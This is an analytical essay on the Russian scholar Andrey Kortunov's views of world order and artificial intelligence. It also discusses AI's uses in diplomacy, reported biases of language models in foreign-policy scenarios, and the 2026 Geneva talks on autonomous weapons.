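# Andrey Kortunov on artificial intelligence and international relations

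## Kortunov's career and his account of a fragmenting world order

Andrey Kortunov is a Russian scholar of international relations and a former head of the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a think tank in Moscow. He has spent most of his career writing about Russian foreign policy and world order, meaning the distribution of power among states and the rules and institutions through which they deal with one another. In recent years he has also written and spoken about artificial intelligence and its effects on relations between states. He generally describes a world in which power spreads to more and more actors while the agreements that bind them weaken. He has held this view since at least 2018, but he has changed his mind about what should follow from it.

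### Career

Kortunov graduated from the Moscow State Institute of International Relations in 1979 and completed his postgraduate studies in 1982 at the Institute for US and Canadian Studies of the USSR Academy of Sciences. NatStrat's *Andrey Kortunov*, a profile by an Indian research centre, gives these dates and lists internships at the Soviet embassies in London and Washington and at the Soviet mission to the United Nations. He stayed at the institute until 1995, rising to deputy director, so his early career was as a specialist on the United States, the Soviet Union's main adversary. He also taught abroad, including at the University of California, Berkeley. Carnegie Council's *Andrei Kortunov* also lists him as a former chairman of the board of the Russian Science Foundation.

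He was RIAC's Director General from 2011 to 2023 and its Academic Director from 2023 to 2025, according to *Andrey Kortunov*, his profile on the website of PIR Center, a Russian research organisation whose advisory board he has sat on since 2003. He remains a member of RIAC and writes for newspapers including *Izvestia* in Russia and *Global Times* in China. On RIAC's website, the byline of Kortunov (2022) now identifies him as an expert of the Valdai Discussion Club. Russia.Post's *Valdai Club* (2026) describes the club as a "Kremlin-backed forum" where Russian strategists meet foreign experts.

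### What RIAC is

President Dmitry Medvedev ordered the creation of RIAC by a decree of 2 February 2010. Its founders were the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Education and Science, the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs and the news agency Interfax. The council links officials with scholars and business, and Medvedev meant it to increase Russia's soft power, its influence by attraction rather than force. It still has close ties to the state. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov chairs the board of trustees, and at the general meeting of 31 March 2026 the members elected the analyst Dmitry Trenin president after Igor Ivanov, a former foreign minister, stepped down (Russian International Affairs Council, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *Thinking foreign policy in Russia* counts RIAC among the country's "big four" state-sponsored think tanks.

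Kortunov therefore wrote for fourteen years from inside an organisation that the Foreign Ministry helped to found. His essays are not statements of policy, and several criticise the language of Lavrov and President Vladimir Putin by name. Still, given his position, his agreement with the ministry is weak evidence of what he would have concluded had he worked elsewhere. His disagreements, including a large one in 2018, are more informative.

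### The case against multipolarity

Multipolarity means a world in which several great powers of comparable strength balance one another. The usual example is the Concert of Europe, the arrangement among the European monarchies after Napoleon's defeat in 1815. The idea is most closely associated in Russia with Yevgeny Primakov, who announced as foreign minister in 1996 that a transition to multipolarity had begun. Russian leaders have since treated multipolarity as both desirable and coming.

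Kortunov disputed this in *Why the World Is Not Becoming Multipolar*, which RIAC published on 27 June 2018 and Russia in Global Affairs also carries in English. Lavrov had described the transition as a long process with no fixed end, but Kortunov could find no historical case of one order growing gradually into another. The orders of 1815, 1919 and 1945 all followed large wars, and the victors built them in their own interests. If the present transition took five decades, from 1995 to 2045, humanity would spend that time in a "grey area" without clear rules. The system might even break up, with each pole shutting itself into its own region.

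He then questioned whether the world was moving toward multipolarity at all. He asked whether the European Union was closer to being an independent pole than ten years earlier, and whether Africa, the Middle East or Latin America had come closer to acting as a pole. He also asked whether the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian grouping led by China and Russia, had become better at taking a common position as it admitted new members. Without a firm yes to each question, he wrote, nobody could claim steady progress. In 2019 he added that no reliable set of indicators existed for measuring the transition. This is a fair complaint against the official view, but it also weakens the claim in his own title that the world is not becoming multipolar, which is just as hard to establish without such indicators.

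The historical comparison is the most developed part of the essay. The members of the Concert of Europe were roughly equal in strength, their rulers shared a language and a culture, and they quarrelled over particular questions rather than the basis of the system. They could also change partners quickly. France fought Russia in the Crimean War, but the two were drawing together a year after the peace treaty of 1856. Kortunov thought it absurd to imagine Russia trading its partnership with China for an alliance with the United States within two or three years. He partly blamed public opinion. The monarchs of 1815 were free to be generous to a beaten France, while the elected leaders of 1919 answered to voters who wanted Germany punished. Politicians have since become more dependent on public moods.

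His objection on behalf of smaller countries challenged official doctrine more directly. Putin had said in 2017 that few countries have sovereignty, and counted Russia among them. Kortunov answered that this confuses two kinds of equality. States will never be equal in size or resources, but that does not mean they should have unequal rights. Citizens also differ, yet they are equal before the law. He also did not expect small states to gather willingly around the nearest great power, because states that need a protector tend to prefer a remote one. Portugal has long kept its distance from Spain, and Vietnam from China.

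He also doubted that anyone could still calculate a balance of power. South Korea cannot guarantee its own security without help, yet he called it one of two superpowers in smartphones, because only Samsung competed with Apple worldwide. As the kinds of strength multiply, including technology and reputation, there is no longer a single measure by which poles could be equal.

Kortunov went on to argue that much Russian talk of multipolarity was about two camps. He said phrases such as "the collective West" divide the world into friends who are always right and enemies who are always wrong, a habit he called a relic of Soviet thinking. In 2019 he traced it to the Soviet doctrine that every epoch has one "main contradiction", and he found seven versions of that contradiction in current debate, from order against chaos to the United States against everyone else. A real multipolar system could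 not work this way, he argued, because its members must be free to change sides. If the world did settle into two camps, he thought it would most likely be a contest between the United States and China. *The Coming Bipolarity and Its Implications* (Zhao and Kortunov, 2020), which he wrote with a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, acknowledged that neither Beijing nor official Moscow accepts that the world is heading towards bipolarity.

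In 2018 Kortunov recommended multilateralism instead of multipolarity. In a multilateral order, states conduct affairs through shared rules and institutions, whatever their relative power. His main example was the European Union, which he called the most successful integration project in the modern world despite its troubles. He wrote that such an order limits the strong for the sake of the whole, much as traffic rules restrict the owner of a Lamborghini more than other drivers. He admitted that the model has no precedent on a world scale and may look unrealistic. He said great powers would have to make major concessions but did not explain why they would accept such limits. In 2019 he conceded that if the world was not moving towards multipolarity, it was certainly not moving towards multilateralism either. He then considered what shocks might reunite a divided world, and listed artificial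 intelligence out of control alongside a large war and a new Great Depression.

### After February 2022

By Kortunov's account, a large war had come before every new world order. In his 2022 working paper for RIAC, *Restoration, reformation, revolution?*, he considers whether Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine would lead to another. In the introduction he calls the war a "Russia–Ukraine conflict" and discusses its consequences abroad, leaving aside who was responsible for it. He cites forecasts from that year that output would fall by 45.1 per cent in Ukraine and 11.2 per cent in Russia, and that growth would be lower in 143 countries that produce 86 per cent of the world's income. Thirty-six countries got more than half of their imported wheat from Russia and Ukraine.

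The central question is whether the war was an interruption, after which the world would return to something like normal, or showed where the world was already heading. Optimists expected trade and finance to hold, and hoped that the shock would lead to firmer security guarantees. Pessimists expected the world economy to split for good and arms control never to recover fully. Kortunov called the possible outcomes restoration, reformation and revolution, and considered the likelihood of each debatable. His tone had changed since 2018, when he could still end with a programme. By 2022 he was asking whether the international system would survive at all. *Restoration, reformation, or revolution?* (Kortunov, 2023) developed the same question for an academic journal.

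### Multipolarity as a precondition

By 2024 Kortunov no longer presented multipolarity and multilateralism as rivals. In *International Multilateralism in a Non-Hegemonic World*, an essay for the journal *Horizons*, Kortunov (2024) defines multipolarity as the presence of three or more independent centres of decision, and multilateralism as one way such centres can deal with each other. He argues that real multilateralism requires at least the beginnings of multipolarity, because a world with one or two dominant powers has too few independent participants. Multipolarity can exist without multilateralism, however, because the poles may act alone or strike deals in pairs.

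Much of the reasoning behind this revision probably predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The *Horizons* essay adapts an earlier RIAC report of the same name and treats Joe Biden's election in November 2020 as a new opportunity for cooperation.

The essay also explains why Kortunov thinks existing institutions are failing. They developed under two hegemons and then under one, which shaped how they work. In his account, NATO's members were never equals, and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact was even more "pseudo-multilateral". Each bloc assumed that its members shared values, built heavy bureaucracies suited to a slow-moving world, and limited companies and civil society to observing. After the Cold War, the West tried to extend its own institutions to everyone else, with some success in trade and much less in finance and security. Kortunov argues that adding new poles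 to old institutions does not fix them. If India, Brazil or Japan became permanent members of the UN Security Council, agreement there would be harder to reach than it is now. India and Pakistan brought their dispute into the SCO when they joined. He concludes that unless relations between the great powers change, more poles mean more risks, and the network of agreements has to become denser faster than the number of players grows.

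Kortunov (2024) gave Russian readers the fullest version of his account in *Многополярность и многосторонность* ("Multipolarity and Multilateralism"), which sets out a grid with two axes. One axis shows how power is distributed, from a single pole to many. The other shows how willing states are to follow common rules, from unilateral through bilateral to multilateral conduct. Using Marxist terms, he calls the distribution of power the base and the conduct the superstructure, and adds that conduct can sometimes change before the distribution of power does.

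Kortunov thinks multilateral agreements last when the participants want to solve a problem rather than defeat one another, when each of them accepts concessions, and when they decide at the outset how to carry the agreements out. Participants also need "diffuse reciprocity", a readiness to give something up now in the expectation that partners will make up for it later, at a time and in a form nobody can yet specify. He does not include shared values among these conditions. He rejects the claim that only liberal democracies can sustain such agreements, and thinks common values may eventually result from cooperation.

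Kortunov's argument is weakest on enforcement. He says that institutions must be able to compel sovereign states to keep their word, but he also argues that a true balance of interests would leave everyone equally motivated to comply, and that evasion shows the agreement was only "pseudo-multilateral". By that definition, no failure could count against multilateralism. He also remarks that "revisionist" states, those that want to overturn the existing order, have little room in full multilateral formats. He does not say which states he means, a noticeable omission given Russia's own demand for a new order.

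Because great-power confrontation makes diffuse reciprocity extremely hard, Kortunov expects multilateralism to survive mostly as "project multilateralism", in which states, companies and other bodies form shifting coalitions around a single task. He concedes that these coalitions are unstable and selective. He expects small and middle-sized countries to lead them more often than great powers, which are used to dealing with weaker partners one at a time and exploiting their advantage. He lists managing technical progress among the problems that need such coalitions, and notes that the countries fast becoming the internet's main users are almost absent from talks on governing it.

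### Remarks of 2025 and 2026

Kortunov's recent public remarks are closer to the official line. TASS, the Russian state news agency, interviewed him at a forum in Beijing on 3 July 2025. In the resulting article, *Russia, China cultivate genuine multilateralism through BRICS, SCO*, he praises the SCO and BRICS, the group that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed and later enlarged, for reaching "genuine" consensus, and he calls American alliances hierarchical. His essay in *Horizons* made the same point about hierarchy, but applied it to Moscow's alliances as well and used the SCO to illustrate how new members make agreement harder. He also speaks of a "global majority" whose positions diverge from those of the West, which is very close to the two-camp language he criticised in 2018. A short interview with a state agency is weaker evidence of his views than a long article,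 but the shift in vocabulary is clear.

That interview was mainly about Western sanctions, which raise the issue of technological sovereignty, a state's ability to build and control the technology it depends on. A country has it in payments, for example, if its banks can settle accounts over a network that no foreign government can switch off. Kortunov told TASS that BRICS and the SCO help their members develop new payment systems and technological platforms that do not depend on the West. He describes a collective version of this sovereignty, in which each member relies on its partners instead of the West.

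Kortunov still stands apart from much of the Russian debate on multipolarity. In an article on the annual Valdai meeting for *Russia in Global Affairs* (2025), the journal's editor, Fyodor Lukyanov, called multipolarity "the reality we inhabit". RIAC's new president, Trenin, likewise says that Russia's struggle for a multipolar world "has already been won". Kortunov wrote in 2024 that it was too early to say any settled system had replaced the American-led one, and he has never treated the number of poles as an achievement in itself. In May 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) quoted him praising China's multilateralism on the grounds that multipolarity without multilateralism "will not bring peace and stability".

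## What Kortunov has said about AI, from RIAC's early work to 2026

Kortunov's position on AI is much harder to establish than his position on world order. In 2019 he listed out-of-control AI among the shocks that might bring a divided world back together, and he attended a conference session on AI and global security while he ran RIAC. Neither shows how he thinks AI will change diplomacy, state power or alliances. His general writing on technology and rivalry offers some clues, but applying it to AI is an inference.

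### RIAC's early work on AI

In 2018, when Kortunov was Director General, RIAC published Working Paper No. 44, a Russian-language study of the international and social consequences of AI. Kortunov was not one of its five authors. One was D. R. Scheftelowitsch, listed in RIAC's *Experts* as a specialist in autonomous decision-making systems at TU Dortmund University. Igor Ivanov was editor-in-chief. The paper is evidence of RIAC's interest in AI under Kortunov, but not of his own opinion.

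RIAC also co-organised the session he attended, at the OpenTalks.AI 2.0 conference in Moscow, which it called the largest AI forum in Russia. The session covered the impact of AI on international relations and global security, and the ethical use of AI to avoid a new arms race. The other participants, mainly from technology and business, included Esther Dyson, a board member of the Russian internet company Yandex, and Olga Afanasyeva, chief operating officer of the AI company GoodAI. Ivan Timofeev, RIAC's programme director and one of the working paper's editors, moderated. RIAC's notice does not include Kortunov's remarks. It gives the dates as 7 to 9 February without a year, but it lists him as Director General, so the session took place no later than 2023.

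The state-backed council later ran a project on AI, with events in 2019 that included a lecture on human rights by Steve Crown, a Microsoft lawyer. One article that RIAC published under the project warned that Russia could not aspire to global leadership while it lagged in developing and deploying "super-deep" neural networks. Another contributor argued that technologically advanced states can and should cooperate to stop "anti-social actors" from misusing information technology. RIAC does not credit either piece to Kortunov.

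### AI as a shock that could unite states

Kortunov's 2019 remark partly fits his reading of history. If earlier world orders all followed large wars, a new order that emerged without one would presumably need some other shock. Out-of-control AI is a plausible one because it could threaten every government at once.

That threat would produce cooperation only if governments recognised it in time, believed it endangered them as much as their rivals, and expected to gain more from restraint than from pressing ahead. The last premise is the weakest, and Kortunov gives reason to doubt it because he sees great powers as inclined to exploit their advantage. A government that believes it is ahead in AI has a similar reason to keep going.

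Another difficulty is that each of the wars he cites left victors who could set terms, whereas an AI disaster might leave none. His list also included a new Great Depression, but the original one is not an encouraging precedent. In the 1930s governments raised tariffs and retreated into rival trading blocs, although they were all suffering from the same slump.

In 2024 he proposed a more modest "project multilateralism," with technical progress among its tasks. It would be easier to start than a new world order, and it does not require a catastrophe first. However, the most advanced AI systems come from the United States and China, so a coalition without those countries could regulate how its members use AI but would have little control over how it develops.

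### Rivalry over technology

Kortunov wrote 48 columns for *Global Times* between July 2020 and October 2024, and none mentions AI in its headline or summary. He may still have discussed it in the text of a column, or elsewhere. The columns are a better guide to his thinking on other technological contests. In February 2024 he wrote that humankind must choose "the Star Trek path over the Star Wars path" in space if it wants to survive and prosper. Two months later he warned that the militarisation of world politics was turning international relations into a zero-sum game, in which the goal is to defeat the opponent rather than solve a problem.

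In a column on icebreakers that July, he wrote that the "good news" was that the West might lack the resources and political will for a large race against Moscow and Beijing. He was welcoming a possible advantage for Russia and China, whereas in his columns on space and the arms race he treats competition as a danger to everyone. Applied to AI, that view of competition would favour common limits, while his attitude on icebreakers would favour whatever keeps Russia and China ahead.

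Kortunov wrote in November 2020 that "no US-China-Russia triangle exists now". In August 2024 he disputed the view, popular especially in the West, that Russia is gradually becoming China's junior partner. AI could make his position harder to defend. The shared technological platforms he praised to TASS in 2025 would not necessarily help, because if Russia replaced American chips or models with Chinese ones, it would still depend on a foreign supplier, and on a much larger partner.

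### Diplomats and the sources of power

Others in Kortunov's professional circle have written directly about AI and diplomacy. Yaroslav Lissovolik, a RIAC member, reports that China has been using AI to help its diplomats anticipate how events might unfold, and that AI increasingly supports trade negotiations. Timofey Bordachev, programme director of the Valdai Discussion Club, introduced a report on AI as an international phenomenon by young Russian and Chinese authors from a Valdai programme. He describes AI as pervasive but not yet fully understood. Kortunov's connections to both organisations do not show that he shares either man's views.

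His 2018 claim that strength no longer has a single measure is more relevant to the question of power. AI might support this claim by adding one more kind of strength. But if the same AI systems improve a country's army, industry and scientific research together, computing capacity (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run these systems) could become close to a common measure of strength. A balance of power would then be easier to calculate than he supposed, though the poles might be very unequal.

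## How other analysts responded, and what events up to 2026 show

It is unclear whether any analyst has responded in print to Kortunov's views on AI. His known remarks are brief, so critics have had little to dispute. Shtrykova and Fedorov (2026) do not cite him in *Искусственный интеллект как фактор трансформации международных отношений* ("Artificial Intelligence as a Factor in the Transformation of International Relations"), a review of Russian and foreign publications. One review cannot show how widely he is read, and this one relies mainly on foreign authors, with only three of its nineteen references in Russian, one of them a news report.

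Other Russian analysts and officials have written about AI and international relations, though not in reply to Kortunov. Their arguments overlap with his on whether technology makes states more or less willing to cooperate, and on who depends on whom.

### AI in diplomacy

Kortunov has made no known prediction about how AI will change diplomats' work, so evidence on this subject cannot prove him right or wrong. One of his general conditions for lasting agreements is that the participants want to solve a problem rather than defeat one another. The evidence is relevant to that condition because AI could help negotiators pursue either aim.

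Lissovolik mostly hopes for the first. He thinks AI could build trust between the parties to a dispute if its procedures are impartial, transparent and open to checking. He suggests that countries develop such systems jointly, so that nobody relies on a rival's product. He imagines regional and global platforms that would warn of trouble early, work out negotiating strategies and help settle disputes. He also wants the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to develop AI capabilities, partly so that poorer countries can share in them.

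His main example, IBM's Cognitive Trade Advisor, works differently. IBM created it during trade talks between Canada and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. It answers questions about rules of origin, which determine the country a product counts as coming from, and can profile the other side's negotiators. Lissovolik says it gives the country using it a competitive advantage. He expects such tools to be especially useful to poorer states, which often lack trained negotiators, but richer states can buy the same tools or better ones. The newest source he cites dates from October 2019, so he was probably writing before language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) could draft an agreement.

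Impartiality has also proved harder than he hoped. In February 2025 Atalan, Reynolds and Jensen published a study of language models at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Shtrykova and Fedorov report that it covered 400 foreign-policy scenarios and 60,000 questions. Some widely used models leaned clearly towards escalation in a crisis. All of them were more likely to recommend forceful action to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. The models also tended to favour cooperation, especially in American and British policy. The researchers attributed this to how often Western-led institutions appear in the historical material the models are trained on.

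The difference between countries is a serious problem for Lissovolik's proposal, because a mediator that advises the two sides differently is not impartial. However, the researchers measured what models recommended in invented scenarios, not what a foreign ministry would do with the advice. Developers have since replaced the models of early 2025 several times, and the newer ones may behave differently.

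In a smaller exercise at the Munich Security Conference in 2025, the research group FP Analytics asked 28 experts to predict the outcome of an imaginary security conference held by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It gave the same task to ChatGPT and to DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The two models gave broadly similar answers, which overlapped with the experts', but the experts thought of more possibilities and described them in more detail, particularly possible hostile acts against the United States. If many ministries consult similar models, they may all overlook the same moves.

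Foreign ministries have reasons to adopt the technology anyway. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) makes a case for reform at the US State Department, arguing that it must lead in this field to keep America's global edge. The summary published by Harvard's Belfer Center lists uses such as drafting speeches, analysing video of Security Council debates, sorting consular emails and simulating negotiations. Slunkin forecasts that over the next five years AI will shorten reaction times and reduce the influence of any foreign service that falls behind. In the short term he expects it to remain a tool that diplomats use, and Lissovolik similarly thinks diplomacy will be one of the last professions to give way to AI.

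Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's special representative for foreign investment and economic cooperation, described a similar use in November 2026. He told TASS that AI helps in preparing for negotiations, according to the Russian news site APN (2026). He said one can ask it what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then how to make the text reflect Russia's position more fully and address its concerns. He named no particular negotiation in the quoted remarks, so they show that a senior Russian envoy values the method, but not that it has changed an agreement. The second question is meant to get better terms for Russia, but a negotiator could just as easily ask which terms both sides would accept, which is closer to what Kortunov recommends.

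APN also noted that Dmitriev had recently talked about discussing Russia with Grok, an American model, and that it was unclear whether he meant a Russian system this time. An official who uses a foreign model to work out his country's position may reveal that position to a foreign company.

### Power and dependence

In 2025, Kortunov proposed that members of BRICS and the SCO build platforms together to address technological dependence. Maria Zakharova, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, described the danger in much stronger terms that summer. The title of her article in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the government newspaper, works the Russian abbreviation for AI into the word "neocolonialism". Shtrykova and Fedorov quote her argument that countries outside the "golden billion", a Russian phrase for the population of the rich world, face a new form of dependence. They would depend on foreign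 equipment and software, and on how others had tuned the algorithms used in logistics, education, medicine and the management of public opinion. Zakharova considers this subtler than colonial rule but more pervasive and longer lasting.

The mechanism is plausible, because a government that runs its schools or hospitals on a model it cannot inspect or retrain has to accept the developer's choices. But this is true of any developer, including a Chinese or Russian one. Zakharova also sets the "golden billion" against everyone else, which is the kind of two-camp language that Kortunov criticised in 2018.

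E. V. Garcia, a Brazilian diplomat whose account Shtrykova and Fedorov also summarise, describes a more complicated situation. Many governments in Africa and South-East Asia have turned to China for affordable 5G networks. If they move too close to Beijing, they risk American sanctions or the loss of American markets and technology. Large companies also design their products for the United States and China, so the products may be unavailable or unsuitable elsewhere. Garcia thinks few middle-income countries could carry out a full national digital strategy without international cooperation. His account fits Kortunov's view that smaller states do not willingly gather around one great power, but it suggests they have fewer options than Kortunov implied.

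Some of America's allies have similar worries. V. Šucha, a Slovak professor and former European Commission official, wrote in April 2026 that no European parliament had debated NATO's 2025 purchase of the Maven Smart System. This American platform analyses intelligence and directs strikes, and US forces used it in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Shtrykova and Fedorov add that Washington did not clear that campaign with its NATO allies. Šucha wants European states to invest in their own military AI. His complaint supports Kortunov's description of American alliances as hierarchical, at least in AI, but it does not show whether BRICS or the SCO would treat their weaker members better.

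Russia's ability to contribute to a shared platform is also in doubt. Pomozova and Litvak (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, recall that before 2020 observers wrote of an AI race between the United States, China, the European Union and Russia, but now mention only the first two. The 2023 Global AI Index ranked Russia 19th for infrastructure and 39th for research, while an Oxford index of government readiness put it 38th and China 16th. Other studies rate Russian specialists highly, especially in military research, and Pomozova and Litvak think Russia can still do enough of its own work to avoid depending on others. Rankings from 2023 are too old to settle that question in 2026, but a lasting gap with China would count against Kortunov's denial that Russia is becoming China's junior partner.

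Pomozova and Litvak doubt that AI has yet changed the nature of competition between states. They think this competition still rests on military power, which comes from science, technology and the economy. Bordachev gives AI a larger role in his introduction to the Valdai report, whose lead author was Anna Sytnik of St Petersburg State University. He writes that AI is already shaping what states can do, what they decide and how they carry out their decisions. The report examines AI's effect on "the overall power potential of states", a phrase that implies the kind of single measure Kortunov doubted in 2018. Bordachev also describes the report as academically neutral and free of state propaganda, but his assurance is weak evidence because the Valdai Club is close to the Kremlin.

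### Common dangers and common values

Pomozova and Litvak come close to Kortunov's suggestion that out-of-control AI might unite a divided world. They accept that such a danger could give states a reason to adopt common rules, and point out that governments have cooperated before on nuclear weapons and human cloning. But the leading countries increasingly see AI as a source of growth and national power, so they are reluctant to restrain themselves. Each also fears that the checks needed to verify compliance with a treaty would benefit its competitors.

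Their comparison with COVID-19, though imperfect, is a problem for Kortunov's idea. The pandemic threatened every country at once, yet it worsened relations between the two leading powers, the United States and China, which ended up accusing each other of social and political failure. The threats differ because governments could partly protect their own populations from the virus by closing borders and buying vaccines, and neither measure would do much against an AI system out of control.

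Agreement on general principles has not helped much either. Pomozova and Litvak find that American, European, Chinese and Russian documents all promise safety, transparency and respect for human rights, often in almost the same words. The aims behind them differ. The United States, Europe and Russia stress superiority in AI, while a Chinese position paper from November 2022 refers to the well-being of all mankind, which could be a bid for leadership in AI ethics. Russia's strategy requires that ethical norms not slow the development of AI.

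They propose that countries with similar values write joint codes of conduct and form "ethical coalitions". Russia could be influential in these even though it is far behind in the technology. They think Russia's caution about ideology in data may give it an advantage, but they also quote Putin's wish for traditional culture to guide technical progress, which is itself ideological.

The coalitions that Kortunov expects do not depend on shared values. For AI, this approach seems more useful than one that does, because the United States and China might never begin an agreement if they had to share values first. Garcia's argument supports this, since he doubts that digital agreements among like-minded countries will have much legitimacy unless they take account of states that see things differently. But his doubt also applies to Kortunov's "project multilateralism", whose coalitions are selective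 by design.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Talks held in Geneva in 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) offer a partial test of these ideas. The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose five protocols ban or restrict weapons such as blinding lasers and landmines. Since 2014, its members have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. In 2016 they set up a group of government experts on the subject.

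That group last met from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The *Washington Post* reported that Russia and the United States had effectively blocked work on a binding agreement and secured the removal of several provisions on human control over AI decisions. Leonov (2026), an editor at the Russian news site Lenta.ru, asked Vadim Kozyulin, chief researcher at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, about this accusation. Kozyulin replied that the two countries were improving the document by removing value judgements and bringing it into line with existing humanitarian law. He blamed other participants for adding language on human rights and ethics, and asked how experts were supposed to turn respect for human dignity into treaty provisions. His question about drafting is reasonable, but it is easier to write a rule requiring human control over an attack than one requiring respect for dignity.

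His explanation fits the next round less well. The treaty's review conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of the 21st. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes the conference in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

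The majority then gave way step by step to keep Russia and the United States on board. By about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft had dropped its promise of a treaty and committed states only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the prohibitions. An hour and a half later both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status remains open. Talks will continue for two more years, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Concern for humanitarian law does not explain the reported objection to the word "negotiate", and Løvold also reports that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

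The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 helps explain American reluctance. Shtrykova and Fedorov report that its stated purpose is to make the United States the undisputed leader in AI-enabled fighting forces. In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reports a warning from humanitarian groups that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy.

The talks are a poor test of Kortunov's suggestion that a shock could unite states. An autonomous weapon that works as intended benefits the army that owns it, whereas an AI system out of control would endanger its owner too. The talks are more relevant to his long-standing objection to dividing the world into two camps. Despite their hostility over Ukraine, Moscow and Washington both resisted binding rules that most of the other participants wanted, a division that the term "the collective West" does not describe.

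The CCW's consensus rule also raises a difficulty for Kortunov's praise of consensus in BRICS and the SCO. Any member can refuse a text, which gives a veto to small countries but also to great powers that do not want limits on their weapons. In 2018 Kortunov wanted rules that would restrain powerful states for the common good, but the consensus rule in Geneva allowed those states to refuse them.

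His expectation that small and middle-sized countries would lead new coalitions fared better, since a majority without Russia or the United States consists mostly of such countries. Løvold concludes that these countries will have to seek rules outside the CCW. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a precedent, which more than a hundred states signed after they were disappointed by progress under the CCW. Russia and the United States never joined that treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably begin without them too.
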